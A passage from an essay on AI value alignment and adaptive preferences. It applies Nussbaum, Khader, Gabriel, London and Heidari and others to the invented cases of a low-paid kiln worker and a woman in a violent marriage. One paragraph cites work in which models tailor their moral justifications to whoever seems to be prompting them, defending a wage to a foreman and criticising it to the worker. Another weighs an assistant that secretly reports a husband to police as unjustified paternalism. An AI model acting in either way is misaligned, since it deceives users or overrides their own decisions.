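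A learner might even infer norms from behaviour. Edelman and colleagues point to models that do this when many people act alike and their individual desires don't explain it. If every woman at the kiln would like more money and none of them asks, the learner could infer a norm against women asking. That would be better than recording that the women are content, but the developer would still have to choose what to do with the norm. An assistant that follows local norms would advise Jayamma to keep quiet, whereas a filter that removes the influence of norms would discount her silence.

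Role norms apply to the assistant, not to Jayamma. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already rely on them, whatever they say about human preferences. Developers usually ask raters which of two answers is more helpful, harmless or truthful, and a rater can answer without wanting either one, just as a dog show judge need not want to own the winner. The ratings are then evidence about what makes a good answer. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide whether a woman's acceptance of a low wage is distorted before asking how a good assistant should treat her.

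Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant stays uncertain about what people want, helps them make informed choices, and does not pretend to know which option is best when the options are hard to compare. It also lets people's values change without manipulating them. Such an assistant could tell Jayamma about the dairy and the law on equal pay, and leave the decision to her. It would not show Bob conspiracy theories to make him easier to please. Role norms can therefore distinguish these two cases, which Carroll and colleagues' scores could not, because an assistant's job includes informing people but not misleading them.

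However, role norms are often too general to decide a case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of preference data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who must interpret abstract principles and decide which takes priority. It argues that current methods give annotators too much discretion with too little scrutiny. If one reply calms Jayamma's worries about money and another explains how to complain, both are helpful, and the norm alone does not rank them.

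The remaining standard is a fair agreement. Gabriel thinks that even someone who found the true moral theory could not convince everybody else of it by evidence and reason, so building it into AI would impose it on people who disagree. He thinks it would be better to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse for their own reasons. He considers three sources for these principles: existing agreement on matters such as human rights, what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, and fair ways of voting or deliberating. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling go further and argue that AI should be aligned with the principles that result from fair processes.

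Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate separate standards for each kind of AI system, so that self-driving cars follow the rules of the road and assistants avoid harmful language. The developer should be able to justify each standard to everyone on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome. Where negotiation is impractical, a system could follow the standards that people would agree on if they did negotiate.

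Current training methods fall well short of this. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and written constitutions all fail to give a model's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality.

### Asking people which values are wiser

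Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a procedure called the moral graph on a representative sample of 500 Americans. They used three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot first interviewed each participant about what matters in answering the question and recorded the result on a "values card". The interviews were meant to get past slogans. For example, some participants initially wanted the model to quote the Bible against abortion, but ended up caring that the girl could consult mentors she trusts.

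Participants then looked at pairs of cards and judged whether one value was wiser than the other in that situation. Each judgment adds a link to the graph:

$$(\text{context},\ \text{value 1},\ \text{value 2})$$

The link means that value 2 is wiser than value 1 in that context. A developer could use the values that rank highest to choose or write a model's answers, although the researchers left training a model for later work.

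In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, though nobody had named these women as experts. This is encouraging for people in unequal conditions because it suggests that others may recognise relevant experience when they hear about it.

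The percentages are less reassuring because they measure how satisfied people were with the process, and people who are used to having little say may be satisfied with very little. Participants were deciding how to advise someone else, and had no wage or job of their own at stake. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not well suited to situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side can gain only if the other loses. A wage dispute at a kiln can easily be one of these.

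Much can depend on the comparisons, as two of the values from the trial show. One was to help the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy, and the other was to help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. If Jayamma asked about her wage, an assistant following the first value could mention the dairy, while one following the second could send her to an older woman who has put up with the same wage for thirty years.

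Klingefjord and colleagues developed the graph partly in response to Collective Constitutional AI. In that method, members of the public submit short principles and vote on them, and the developer keeps those with the broadest support. The resulting principles include one that AI should actively address historical injustices and another that it should remain unbiased and state only proven facts. A model could apply either principle when Jayamma asks whether her wage is fair.

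Edelman and colleagues present the moral graph as an example of "thick models of value", which record why people value something and what it means socially. They point out that a filter for informed preferences needs a standard for what counts as full information, which a ranking of preferences can't supply.

Thick models would make such standards explicit. For example, a new value might be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one, or if it explains how to balance two old ones. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect. Jayamma might come to think that patience leaves out what other people owe her. But a neighbour could say that her new interest in equal pay leaves out peace at work, and deciding which omission matters would require some further reason. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

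### When the whole community has adapted

Norms, raters and negotiators all come from some society. If everyone near the kiln grew up believing that women's work is worth less, local norms, raters and negotiators will not correct Jayamma's view of the wage.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who defend relative standards, accept that many social norms are oppressive and lead people to want things that seem contrary to their interests. Gabriel, another defender, rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory may decide how people use AI there, and thinks developers may have to build in constraints against oppressive practices that most people in a society support.

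In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan object to negotiated standards because a fair procedure may endorse bad values if the parties hold them. They therefore want any agreement to meet a fixed minimum standard. Their evidence includes Middle Eastern surveys on *wasta*, the use of personal connections. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs this way, and fewer than half of those in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to institutions that serve a few people at everyone else's expense. An assistant that learned these attitudes would help keep those institutions going.

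The answers about bribery support this argument better than the answers about jobs. Someone who says that favouritism is common may hate it, so the nine-in-ten figure is evidence of a practice, not of what people endorse. Even with bribery, someone who rejects "never" may be thinking of a clerk who cannot feed a child on an official salary. It matters whether a society has adapted only its habits or also its ideals, because if its ideals have not adapted, its members can still criticise what they do.

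Unequal conditions can also distort an agreement when nobody's values have adapted to them. Suppose a woman's work at the kiln produces 20 coins a day. Without an agreement she would have 2 coins and the owner, who can hire someone else, would have 10. An agreement therefore creates a surplus of 20 − 2 − 10 = 8 coins, and an even split gives her 2 + 4 = 6. If the dairy hired women and she could earn 8 there, the surplus would be 2 and her kiln wage would be 8 + 1 = 9. Both parties gain from either agreement, but her wage of 6 reflects the dairy's refusal to hire women. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reject this wage, because they mention a fair starting position as one condition for a fair agreement. The parties would then have to settle which starting position is fair before bargaining.

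LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a general-purpose system aligned makes sense only if we say for whom, how far and at what cost. A system may serve the people who build, buy or use it but not the others it affects. LaCroix's main example is software that predicts crime from arrest records. Heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests, so the software sends more police there, and the residents have the least power to correct it.

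Inclusive procedures can reduce conflict over who decides, but LaCroix doubts that they can be fully legitimate when some participants have more power, expertise and information than others. If the kiln's owner bought a system to set wages, the women might agree to it with no way to find out what it was maximising. LaCroix therefore wants continuing oversight through audits, incident reports and ways to contest decisions. These would do more for women who already object to their wages than for those who don't.

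### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Gabriel and Matija Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that a contract-based approach to alignment should centre on impartial deliberation. The best-known model of impartiality is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, would probably want opportunities for human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of these principles would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. People behind the veil would also have a reason to object to lower pay for women, since any of them might turn out to be Jayamma.

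However, people behind the veil need some way to judge how bad it would be to be Jayamma. Suppose 60 men and 40 women work at the kiln, and the men earn 12 coins a day and the women 7. Equal pay would give everyone 10 coins and cost the owner the same. The women have adapted to the present arrangement and rate their satisfaction 7 out of 10, while the men rate theirs 8. Under equal pay, the women's rating would rise to 8, and the men's would fall to 6 because they resent the cut.

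| What the choosers compare | Unequal pay | Equal pay | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Lowest wage | 7 | 10 | Equal pay |
| Average satisfaction | 7.6 | 6.8 | Unequal pay |
| Lowest satisfaction | 7 | 6 | Unequal pay |

If satisfaction determines who is worst off, even choosers who give priority to the worst-off will keep the unequal wages, because they will be protecting the men. Rawls avoided this result by comparing people's shares of a list of goods, such as income and liberty. He thought people have reason to want these goods whatever else they want, so the list did not have to be a full theory of the good life. But the different result here comes from the list, since the choosers are equally ignorant of their own position in all four rows.

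Critics of Rawls also doubt that people can set aside who they are, or that they should ignore what their lives have taught them. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, asks whether a language model could approximate an impartial view in another way. A model has no class, sex or nationality, but it has learned from text by and about many kinds of people, so it might combine their perspectives into a "view from everywhere". Neuman treats people's preferences as evidence about justice but not as the final standard.

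The abstract describes data comparing people, base models (trained only to predict text) and models that developers have tuned further, but the paper contains only a design for this comparison, with no results. Researchers would give a model the same dilemma under three conditions: with no assigned identity, in a role such as employer or worker, and without knowing which position it will occupy. They would give the same dilemmas to people from matching backgrounds. An impartial model's judgments should stay much the same whichever role it plays. If base models already show strong concern for the worst-off, that concern probably comes largely from the training text. If it appears only after tuning, it may reflect the norms in developers' examples and feedback.

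Neuman also proposes dilemmas about invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, and about societies in which a historically dominant group is now the poorest. The dilemmas would show whether a model responds to people's circumstances or to familiar labels.

Some models are likely to fail. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models adapted their moral justifications to who seemed to be prompting them. Such a model might defend the wage to the foreman and criticise it to Jayamma. Neuman adds that affluent and well-connected people produce more of the world's text, and that marginalised groups may appear mainly in descriptions by outsiders. A view from everywhere could therefore include many opinions about women at brick kilns but very few of the women's own. Developers could add the women's testimony, but they would have to decide how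 much weight to give it, and Neuman sees no neutral way to decide. Neuman would let models advise on questions of justice but leave authority with institutions in which the people affected can take part.

### Extra weight for the worst-off, and room for dissent

A developer can also give more weight to the people with the most to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that counts all ratings equally will learn the same insensitivity. They suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most directly, partly because these people tend to know more about it. Where people disagree sharply, the developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* defends the philosopher John Broome's related principle that fairness means respecting claims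 in proportion to their strength.

Giving extra weight to the people affected helps when they notice something that others miss. Vasanti knew that the beatings were bad, so her judgment would have improved a dataset full of ratings from people who thought a wife should put up with them. Extra weight helps less when the people affected have absorbed the norm. Suppose 80 outsiders and 20 women from the kiln compare a reply that tells Jayamma to be patient with one that tells her how to complain, and 64 of the outsiders and 14 of the women prefer the first. That reply wins with 78% of the votes, and it would still win with 70% if the developer counted only the women's votes.

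Giving all the weight to the strongest objection might reverse the result, but that objection could come from a foreman who hates complaints. Broome's principle would exclude the foreman if he has only a strong feeling and not a strong claim. To apply the principle, however, the developer needs to know what gives someone a claim to equal pay, and people who have adapted may disagree about that.

Another option is to keep the views of the six women who preferred the reply about complaining. LaCroix cites two methods meant to preserve disagreement. Jury learning models different raters separately instead of averaging them, and the Habermas Machine uses AI to help people set out, debate and revise competing views. An assistant built this way could tell Jayamma that most women at the kiln advise patience, that some disagree, and why. She would hear an alternative from people in her own position,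 and the developer would not have to declare the majority wrong.

This remedy depends on dissenters who feel free to speak. In the Rwandan survey Baber cites, at most 4% of women rejected the idea that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. A method that protects dissent would keep these women's answers in the data, but to act on those answers, the developer would need a reason to think they were right.

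### Holding a society to its own ideals

People who criticise their society often appeal to its own ideals. Gabriel cites algorithms that recommend whether American prisoners should get parole, which critics have attacked for departing from the ideas of fairness on which the country's justice system is founded. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that an AI system should be compatible with a society's aspirations, expressed in its guiding principles or ideals. Kazeev and Phan think there is a wide gap between how people behave and the kind of society they want. In one survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, though Europeans say they want a fair society with high trust.

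This is probably the best reply to the objection that norms adapt, because unequal conditions rarely change everything a community believes. The owner and workers at the kiln might all say that people should be paid according to their work. The women do heavier work for less money, so their wage would violate a principle that everyone accepts. A filter could then discount Jayamma's acceptance of her wage without relying on an outsider's values.

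The owner could answer that the community also values obedience, or that men deserve more because they support families. Razeghi's point about assistants also applies to societies, since a society's general principles rarely determine how to apply them. A developer who ranks payment by work above obedience is taking sides among the community's ideals. The developer could ask local people which ideal is wiser, as in the moral graph approach, but the conditions that led them to accept the wage may also have led them to rank obedience higher.

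Gabriel proposes countering oppressive local norms by looking for agreement across societies, especially on human rights. Many traditions support protection from physical violence, so this standard could discount Vasanti's belief that beatings were part of a woman's lot. It helps less with Jayamma's wage. Gabriel notes that support is much weaker for rights that oblige others to provide something than for rights against harm, and that human rights mostly concern what states owe individuals. A review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found that they were converging on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed substantially on what these principles mean. Regions such as Africa and South America also had little part in writing the guidelines.

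Requiring agreement across more societies would make the standard less likely to reflect one society's prejudices, but many societies have long paid women less than men. If nearly all of them approved of Jayamma's lower wage, defenders of fair agreement could say that people would reject it under fair conditions, but they would then have to explain what makes conditions fair. A developer who thinks the wage would be bad for Jayamma even if everyone had agreed to it needs a reason that does not depend on agreement.

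## Filtering by what is good for people whatever they want

One such reason is that fair treatment at work is good for Jayamma even if she doesn't want it and nobody has agreed that she should have it. A developer who accepts this reason has adopted an objective welfare standard. The filter then checks a preference against an account of what makes lives go well, so nobody has to predict what Jayamma would want if she were informed or what a fair negotiation would produce.

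### Three accounts of what is wrong with Vasanti's acceptance

Sen argues that being unable to get enough to eat matters in itself, not only because the person minds. He would therefore judge lives by people's capabilities, which he distinguishes from functionings, the things they actually do or are. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well fed.

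Vasanti was badly off in her marriage by this standard, because she had no real opportunity to live without violence while she depended on her husband. Sen has never endorsed a definitive list of capabilities, although Nussbaum observes that the cases he focuses on all involve central capabilities.

Nussbaum does provide a list of ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (planning one's own life); affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each. When a society chooses its basic political principles, she gives no weight to a habitual preference to go without an item, but does count an equally habitual preference to have it. Vasanti had both kinds of preference, since she wanted the beatings to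 stop and also thought that wives had to put up with them. Only her wish for the beatings to stop would count, even if the same upbringing had produced both.

Wanting to be without an opportunity is different from not wanting to use it. Nussbaum describes Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making other women wear it. So Nussbaum's rule would exclude fewer choices than it might seem to. It would exclude a wish that the dairy keep refusing women, but if the dairy started hiring them, it would let Jayamma stay at the kiln, because she could do so and still want the dairy to be open to her. Nussbaum designed the rule for constitutions, so applying it to a reward model would extend it.

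The philosopher Serene Khader uses a less detailed idea of the good but adds a test of how the preference formed. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and we do not think the person would have formed it in good conditions. Khader refers only to basic flourishing because cultures agree more about the minimum a person needs than about the best life.

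Vasanti's decision to stay seems to meet all three conditions. Beatings conflict with anyone's basic flourishing, she made the decision while depending on the man who beat her, and she left once she had somewhere to go. But her ranking of the options may not meet the third, because even a woman who grew up among equals might prefer a home with occasional beatings to no home at all. A learner applying Khader's test should therefore reject the conclusion that Vasanti found the marriage acceptable, but keep the evidence that she feared homelessness.

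Khader's test also helps with the earlier comparison of women choosing a lower-paid post under unequal and equal conditions, where we could not tell from the percentages which group to trust. If the lower-paid post left women short of food, the test would favour the choices made under equal conditions. If both posts paid enough for a healthy and secure life, the test's first condition would not be met, and the filter would not exclude the choices, however large the shift between the groups.

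That result is a problem in Jayamma's case. If she earns enough to keep herself and her children well, her unequal wage may not threaten her basic flourishing, unless basic flourishing includes being treated as an equal. Low thresholds attract wide agreement partly because they don't exclude preferences like hers. Nussbaum's list is more demanding, and she counts Jayamma's equality as a worker among the things worth pursuing.

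Vasanti's husband may also have learned his preferences from an unequal society, but Khader's test would not exclude a preference for an obedient wife, because that preference harms his wife's basic flourishing, not his own. Nussbaum admits that her hopeful stories are mostly about what women come to want for themselves, and that men's habits may be harder to change. To filter out the husband's preference, a developer would need a standard for how people may treat one another.

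### Telling a bad preference from a bad set of options

According to a review of Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader wants to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably from the few options they have. On this view, a preference is faulty because of where it leads, so we can call it faulty without questioning the person's autonomy or blaming their culture. Khader presents this as an alternative to the views of liberal feminists such as Nussbaum, who in Khader's view portray women as victims of backward cultures.

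Robeyns lists three mistakes that Khader warns outsiders about. Outsiders may blame a person's psychology when the problem is a lack of options, misread a trade-off between different parts of a good life, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar class or culture. Calling Vasanti submissive when she had nowhere to go would be an example of the first mistake.

*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a harder case. A mother cannot feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with stable finances. The paper reports that most theorists, following Khader's classification, would call the mother's preference adaptive, but it disagrees and would reserve the term for psychological traits. The mother may have nothing wrong with her psychology and may hate the choice. A filter that simply dropped her choice could leave the girl hungry, while a conventional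 reward model might represent the mother as favouring such marriages.

The case also raises a problem for any list with several items. Hunger puts the daughter below the threshold for health, and a marriage she did not choose may put her below the threshold for practical reason or bodily integrity. The thresholds show that both options are unacceptable, but not which is worse. A defender of the list can reply that this is the right result, because it directs attention to the missing food. That is a good answer for a government, but an assistant advising the mother tonight may find no food aid. It would then need some way to compare the two bad options, and the mother's own judgement may be the best available.

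### Who writes the list

A list of goods could easily reflect the tastes of whoever wrote it. Nussbaum defends hers by saying she revised it after listening to people. Early versions gave little space to property, which she saw as only a means to other things and associated with American arguments against redistributing wealth. Women in India changed her mind, because they cared intensely about equal inheritance and holding land in their own names.

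Robeyns points out that when members of a deprived group are consulted about what belongs on the list, they may leave out whatever they have learned to regard as unattainable. Nussbaum therefore gives more weight to judgements people form when they are informed, secure against desperate need, and free from intimidation and hierarchy. She accepts that these conditions are closely related to the items on the list, so the consultation is not an independent test of it.

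Better evidence might come from people who have lived both with and without a capability. Nussbaum argues that women who learn to read or to stand up to domestic violence do not want to go back, and that Vasanti's story could not plausibly have happened in reverse. Some women return to traditional lives, but they rarely campaign to take the choice away from others. If adaptation worked equally well in both directions, we would expect more of them to campaign this way.

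Much of this evidence comes from women in self-help groups, who may be unusually ready to change. *When Microcredit Doesn’t Empower Poor Women*, however, describes some women who prefer a subordinate position even after receiving small loans meant to free them from it. The essay argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor Baber's explains such cases well, and appeals instead to people's need for recognition from others. Defenders of the list could reply that a loan gives a woman money without necessarily giving her respect or safety. That may be true, but if they explain every such case by some missing capability, no such case could count against the list.

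A just society would also shape what its members want, so their later approval might be another adaptation. Nussbaum replies that people are not infinitely malleable, because culture can blunt desires for food, health, security and the use of reason but cannot remove them. This is convincing for food but less so for play or political participation.

Critics also object that such lists impose Western values. Nussbaum answers by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote in a British prison that Indians had developed the mentality of a good country-house servant and accepted British rule as natural. For Nehru, recognising this adaptation was part of the case against colonialism. The example shows that criticising adapted preferences need not be colonial, although Nehru was writing about his own people.

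Some things that are good for a person may not appeal to them. Railton, who proposed the test of what an informed adviser would want, thought a conception of a person's good would be alienated if it failed to engage that person in any way. Nussbaum's list, for example, includes the ability to live in relation to animals and nature. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on this item, but some participants from South Asia disliked animals and thought it frivolous when people were suffering. Nussbaum kept it, but with less confidence.

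Nussbaum's main reply is that the list contains opportunities, so a person who dislikes animals can ignore them. This answers much of the objection for public policy, but it does not show that access to animals makes that person's life better. Nussbaum also gives desire a supporting role in justifying the list. If most people did not want a capability over a long period, she thinks there might still be arguments that it is good for them, but an important political reason for securing it would be gone.

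### Putting the standard into a learning system

A developer who accepts some such standard could use it as a limit on what the system may optimise. Suppose Vasanti asks an assistant how to keep her husband calm, and the system is choosing between two replies:

| Reply | Predicted approval | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to avoid annoying him | 8 | 2 |
| The same advice, plus how to reach a women's organisation | 6 | 7 |

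If the developer requires a safety score of at least 5, only the second reply is allowed. The developer could instead add the approval score to w times the safety score. The second reply then scores higher if 6 + 7w is greater than 8 + 2w, so w must be above 0.4. But if the first reply's approval score rose to 20, w would have to be above 2.8. Enough approval can outweigh any danger in a weighted sum, and a limit prevents this. Gabriel noted in 2020 that such limits were promising, but that developers had to specify them fully in advance and that trained systems tended to respect them only approximately.

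The developer could also measure objective goods as outcomes, by following up with users some weeks later and rewarding the system if they were safer or healthier. The developer would then be judging the advice by what happened rather than by how it sounded. But Vasanti's safety also depends on her husband, her family and the police, so the developer would need many cases and a comparison group to learn what difference the advice made.

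A grading rubric is quicker to apply. A person or another model could check whether the reply treats the violence as harmful, mentions a safe alternative, and leaves the decision to Vasanti. *Positive Alignment* describes rubrics that the public writes for particular prompts. These rubrics record which answer people prefer and why, which makes the standard easier to inspect and dispute. But a grader still sees only the text, so it may reward a reply that recommends a shelter in a district that has none.

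The most cautious way to use the standard is to treat it as a reason to ask questions. Khader proposes that a development worker who suspects an adaptive preference should work with the people concerned, first to find out how it affects their basic flourishing and then to look for a strategy for change. An assistant could likewise ask Vasanti whether she has anywhere else to stay. If she says no, the problem is probably her lack of options. If she says that her sister has offered a room but a wife's place is at home, her beliefs may matter more. If the suspicion is mistaken, she has only been asked one unnecessary question, although even a question can be dangerous if her husband reads her messages.

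A developer who has only a large dataset cannot question the people whose preferences it records. Robeyns suggests looking for systematic differences in preferences by class, caste, gender or other categories where adaptation is likely. These differences may show that adaptation has occurred, but they do not always allow researchers to remove its effects from the data. Robeyns also doubts that a rigid formula can identify adaptive preferences.

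### A model of what a person can really do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a mathematical model of when an AI system benefits someone. Two people with the same resources may be able to do very different things with them, so the model keeps these factors apart:

- x is the person's resources, such as money, housing and information.
- c is the person's characteristics, such as strength and literacy.
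- s is the social conditions, such as public transport and local norms.
- f is a pattern of use, meaning what the person does with the resources.

Together they produce b, the person's functionings:

$$b = f(x;\, s, c)$$

A woman may have books but be unable to read them because she never learned how, or she may be able to read but have no books because the library is too far away or local custom keeps her out. At a given moment, people can choose among the resources within their reach and the ways of using them, but they cannot choose their characteristics or their society. A person's freedom, Q, is the set of all the functionings they could reach through these choices.

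Some of these options may be terrible, so London and Heidari also define real freedom, Q\*. A function r scores each option by the access it gives to basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and θ is the list of minimum scores:

$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \geq \theta \,\}$$

An option belongs to Q\* only if it reaches the minimum for every capability. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to at least one such option. The minimums do not depend on what the person wants or where they live, although they can vary with severe disability.

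To apply this to Vasanti, suppose that only two capabilities are in doubt and that each has a threshold of 5 out of 10. These scores are invented:

| Option | Bodily integrity | Control over her environment | Reaches both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with her husband | 2 | 6 | No |
| Leave with no help | 8 | 1 | No |
| Leave with her family's help and a loan | 8 | 6 | Yes |

At first she has only the first two options, so Q contains two ways of living and Q\* is empty. If her husband became rich, the second score for staying might rise to 10, which would bring her average to 6, but she would still be below the threshold for bodily integrity. When she learns that her family will take her back and that she can get a loan, the third option enters Q, and Q\* is no longer empty. The model treats information as a resource, so an assistant could add this option by telling her these two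 facts.

The model also includes the person's own values, v, which cover each of the things the person cares about on informed reflection. Suppose Vasanti cares about having a home, being free from beatings, and being a dutiful wife. By her own values, staying might score 6, 2 and 8, and leaving with help might score 6, 8 and 3. Each option is better in one respect, so the model leaves the choice to her.

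If a woman has stopped minding the beatings, the middle score no longer counts. Staying is then as good as leaving for having a home and better for being dutiful, and the offer of help does not advance her life plan. But staying still scores 2 on r for bodily integrity. Adaptation can change v but not r, which is the main attraction of an objective score. London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changes in values to later work.

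London and Heidari set two conditions for an acceptable interaction. It must not empty Q\*, and it must not remove the options that are best by the person's own values unless it leaves something at least as good. The second condition protects Vasanti's option of staying, so an assistant may tell her about the loan but may not trick her into leaving. The first does not apply to her initially, because her Q\* is already empty. In such cases they require at least that the interaction not worsen the person's access to basic capabilities.

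They regard lifting someone over a threshold as the most significant kind of benefit. Taken literally, though, their formula for this benefit excludes Vasanti's case, because it applies only when the interaction improves on an option that was already in Q\*. Their discussion makes clear that they mean to include cases like hers, but a program that followed the formula would leave out the people who most need help.

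London and Heidari say they do not currently intend the model for automated compliance, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries it. They want to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. The example shows why automation would be hard, since the result depends on the threshold of 5 and the score of 2 for a violent home, and somebody chose both numbers.

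The model also shows that an assistant may be able to do little. The assistant can add information to Jayamma's resources, but a hiring rule, which belongs to s, keeps her out of the dairy. London and Heidari insist that whether to change the resources, the person or the society is always an ethical question.

### When a system may override someone

An objective standard could lead to paternalism, since a system built on one may impose what is good for people on them against their wishes. Nussbaum argues that anyone who opposes paternalism must want to protect people's opportunities to choose, and so cannot let those opportunities depend on what the majority happens to want. She compares this to religious liberty. A state can require everyone to respect freedom of conscience without making anyone follow a particular religion, and it can likewise guarantee women the right to work without making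 them take jobs.

Robeyns describes a difficulty that this reply leaves. If Jayamma turned down the dairy job because she believed that such jobs were not for women, respecting her refusal might mean respecting the adaptation. A standard that requires only that she have the opportunity will not detect this.

London and Heidari allow paternalism only when four conditions are met. The person who intervenes must know what the other person would choose if informed, given that other person's own values. The other person must be missing some relevant fact, there must be no way to tell them in time, and the burden of the intervention must not outweigh the risk it averts. They adapt an example in which two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one absent-mindedly boards a downtown train although he wants to go uptown, so the other pulls him off.

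An assistant that secretly reported Vasanti's husband to the police would usually fail this test, because it could have talked to her first. The test is also subjective, even though the entitlements in the model are objective. If a woman fell far below the threshold for bodily integrity, that would still not permit anyone to act against her considered values. A developer who follows London and Heidari can therefore use the objective standard to decide what to offer her, but not to make her choices for her.

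### Interests, flourishing and later judgement

Gabriel makes a less formal case for objective interests. An AI system aligned with them would do what is best for a person, including protecting their health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and sense of self-worth. It would not help people harm themselves through imprudence, and Gabriel thinks it would be less likely to harm others. He treats avoiding damage to human interests as a rough boundary for acceptable AI, alongside safety.

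He does not think interests are enough. Stealing may be in a person's interest, and blaming an innocent person may be in the interest of a society that wants to prevent a riot, but neither would be right. Interests also do not settle whether animals and future people count. These are objections to using welfare as a complete guide to action, not to using it to judge whether Vasanti's acceptance was a good guide to her own welfare.

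*Positive Alignment* proposes human flourishing as a technical target for AI. It combines hedonism, desire theories and objective lists with a fourth theory, on which people flourish by developing virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. The paper treats these as mutually reinforcing, and they often are. Vasanti's case is difficult because they conflict. While she was resigned to the marriage, leaving might have made her less satisfied for a time but safer. The paper does not rank the four theories for such cases.

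The paper responds to the objection of paternalism by arguing that users and communities should decide what the system pursues. One user might authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, and another might want one that just follows instructions. The paper suggests measuring changes in people's autonomy, competence and relationships, and rewarding systems that help users finish a task and learn to do it alone. An assistant could write Vasanti's loan application for her, but it would score better if she could then write the next one herself.

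*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more limited proposal, that providers offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. It cites research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. In one of its examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who is slow to reply. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks it helps the user avoid the truth.

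They consider three training signals for rewarding good advice that unfolds over weeks. The first, which takes the fewest resources, scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. Before using it, researchers would have to check that these features predict real outcomes. The second takes more resources and comes from a model trained to predict from a partial conversation how things will turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by their later results, such as whether the user felt regret.

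Regret has the same weakness here as in Kanwal and Tran's constraints, since Vasanti might regret following advice to be patient only after she had left. Anderson and colleagues also suggest established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives as a whole. The widows near Calcutta who rarely complained of ill health show why such answers may be unreliable. They also suggest the PERMA Profiler, which covers several parts of flourishing, including relationships and meaning. Its makers chose these parts in advance, but people still rate themselves on each.

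All these proposals therefore mix objective and subjective elements:

| Proposal | What does not depend on the user's attitudes | What rests on the user's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| London and Heidari | Minimum levels of basic capabilities | Life plans, and whether paternalism is justified |
| Gabriel on interests | Goods such as health, shelter and education | Part of the evidence, since researchers also ask people what makes their lives go well |
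| *Positive Alignment* | Goods and virtues, including skills people gain | Happiness, considered desires and the goals the system pursues |
| Anderson and colleagues | The accuracy of beliefs and changes in behaviour | Regret, life satisfaction, personal goals and the choice of mode |

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by letting users choose between an assistant that does what they ask, one that thinks with them, and one that challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, and the user can overrule it or switch modes. They acknowledge that defaults and labels can still steer people. The opposite risk is that the people who have adapted most may be the least likely to ask for a challenge. Someone who thinks complaining about a husband is disloyal has little reason to choose an assistant that might encourage it.

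### A floor that is not a theory of welfare

Some developers may want an objective standard without deciding what makes a life go well. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose that every AI system aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a floor. Cultures may vary in everything above it, including manners, family obligations and the balance between economic growth and conservation.

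The floor is objective because each part has a test other than people's approval. Developers can test accuracy against facts and forecasts, and competence against results. They can test honesty by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches the probabilities it assigns internally. Kazeev and Phan judge lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone, and they do not claim that every law is just.

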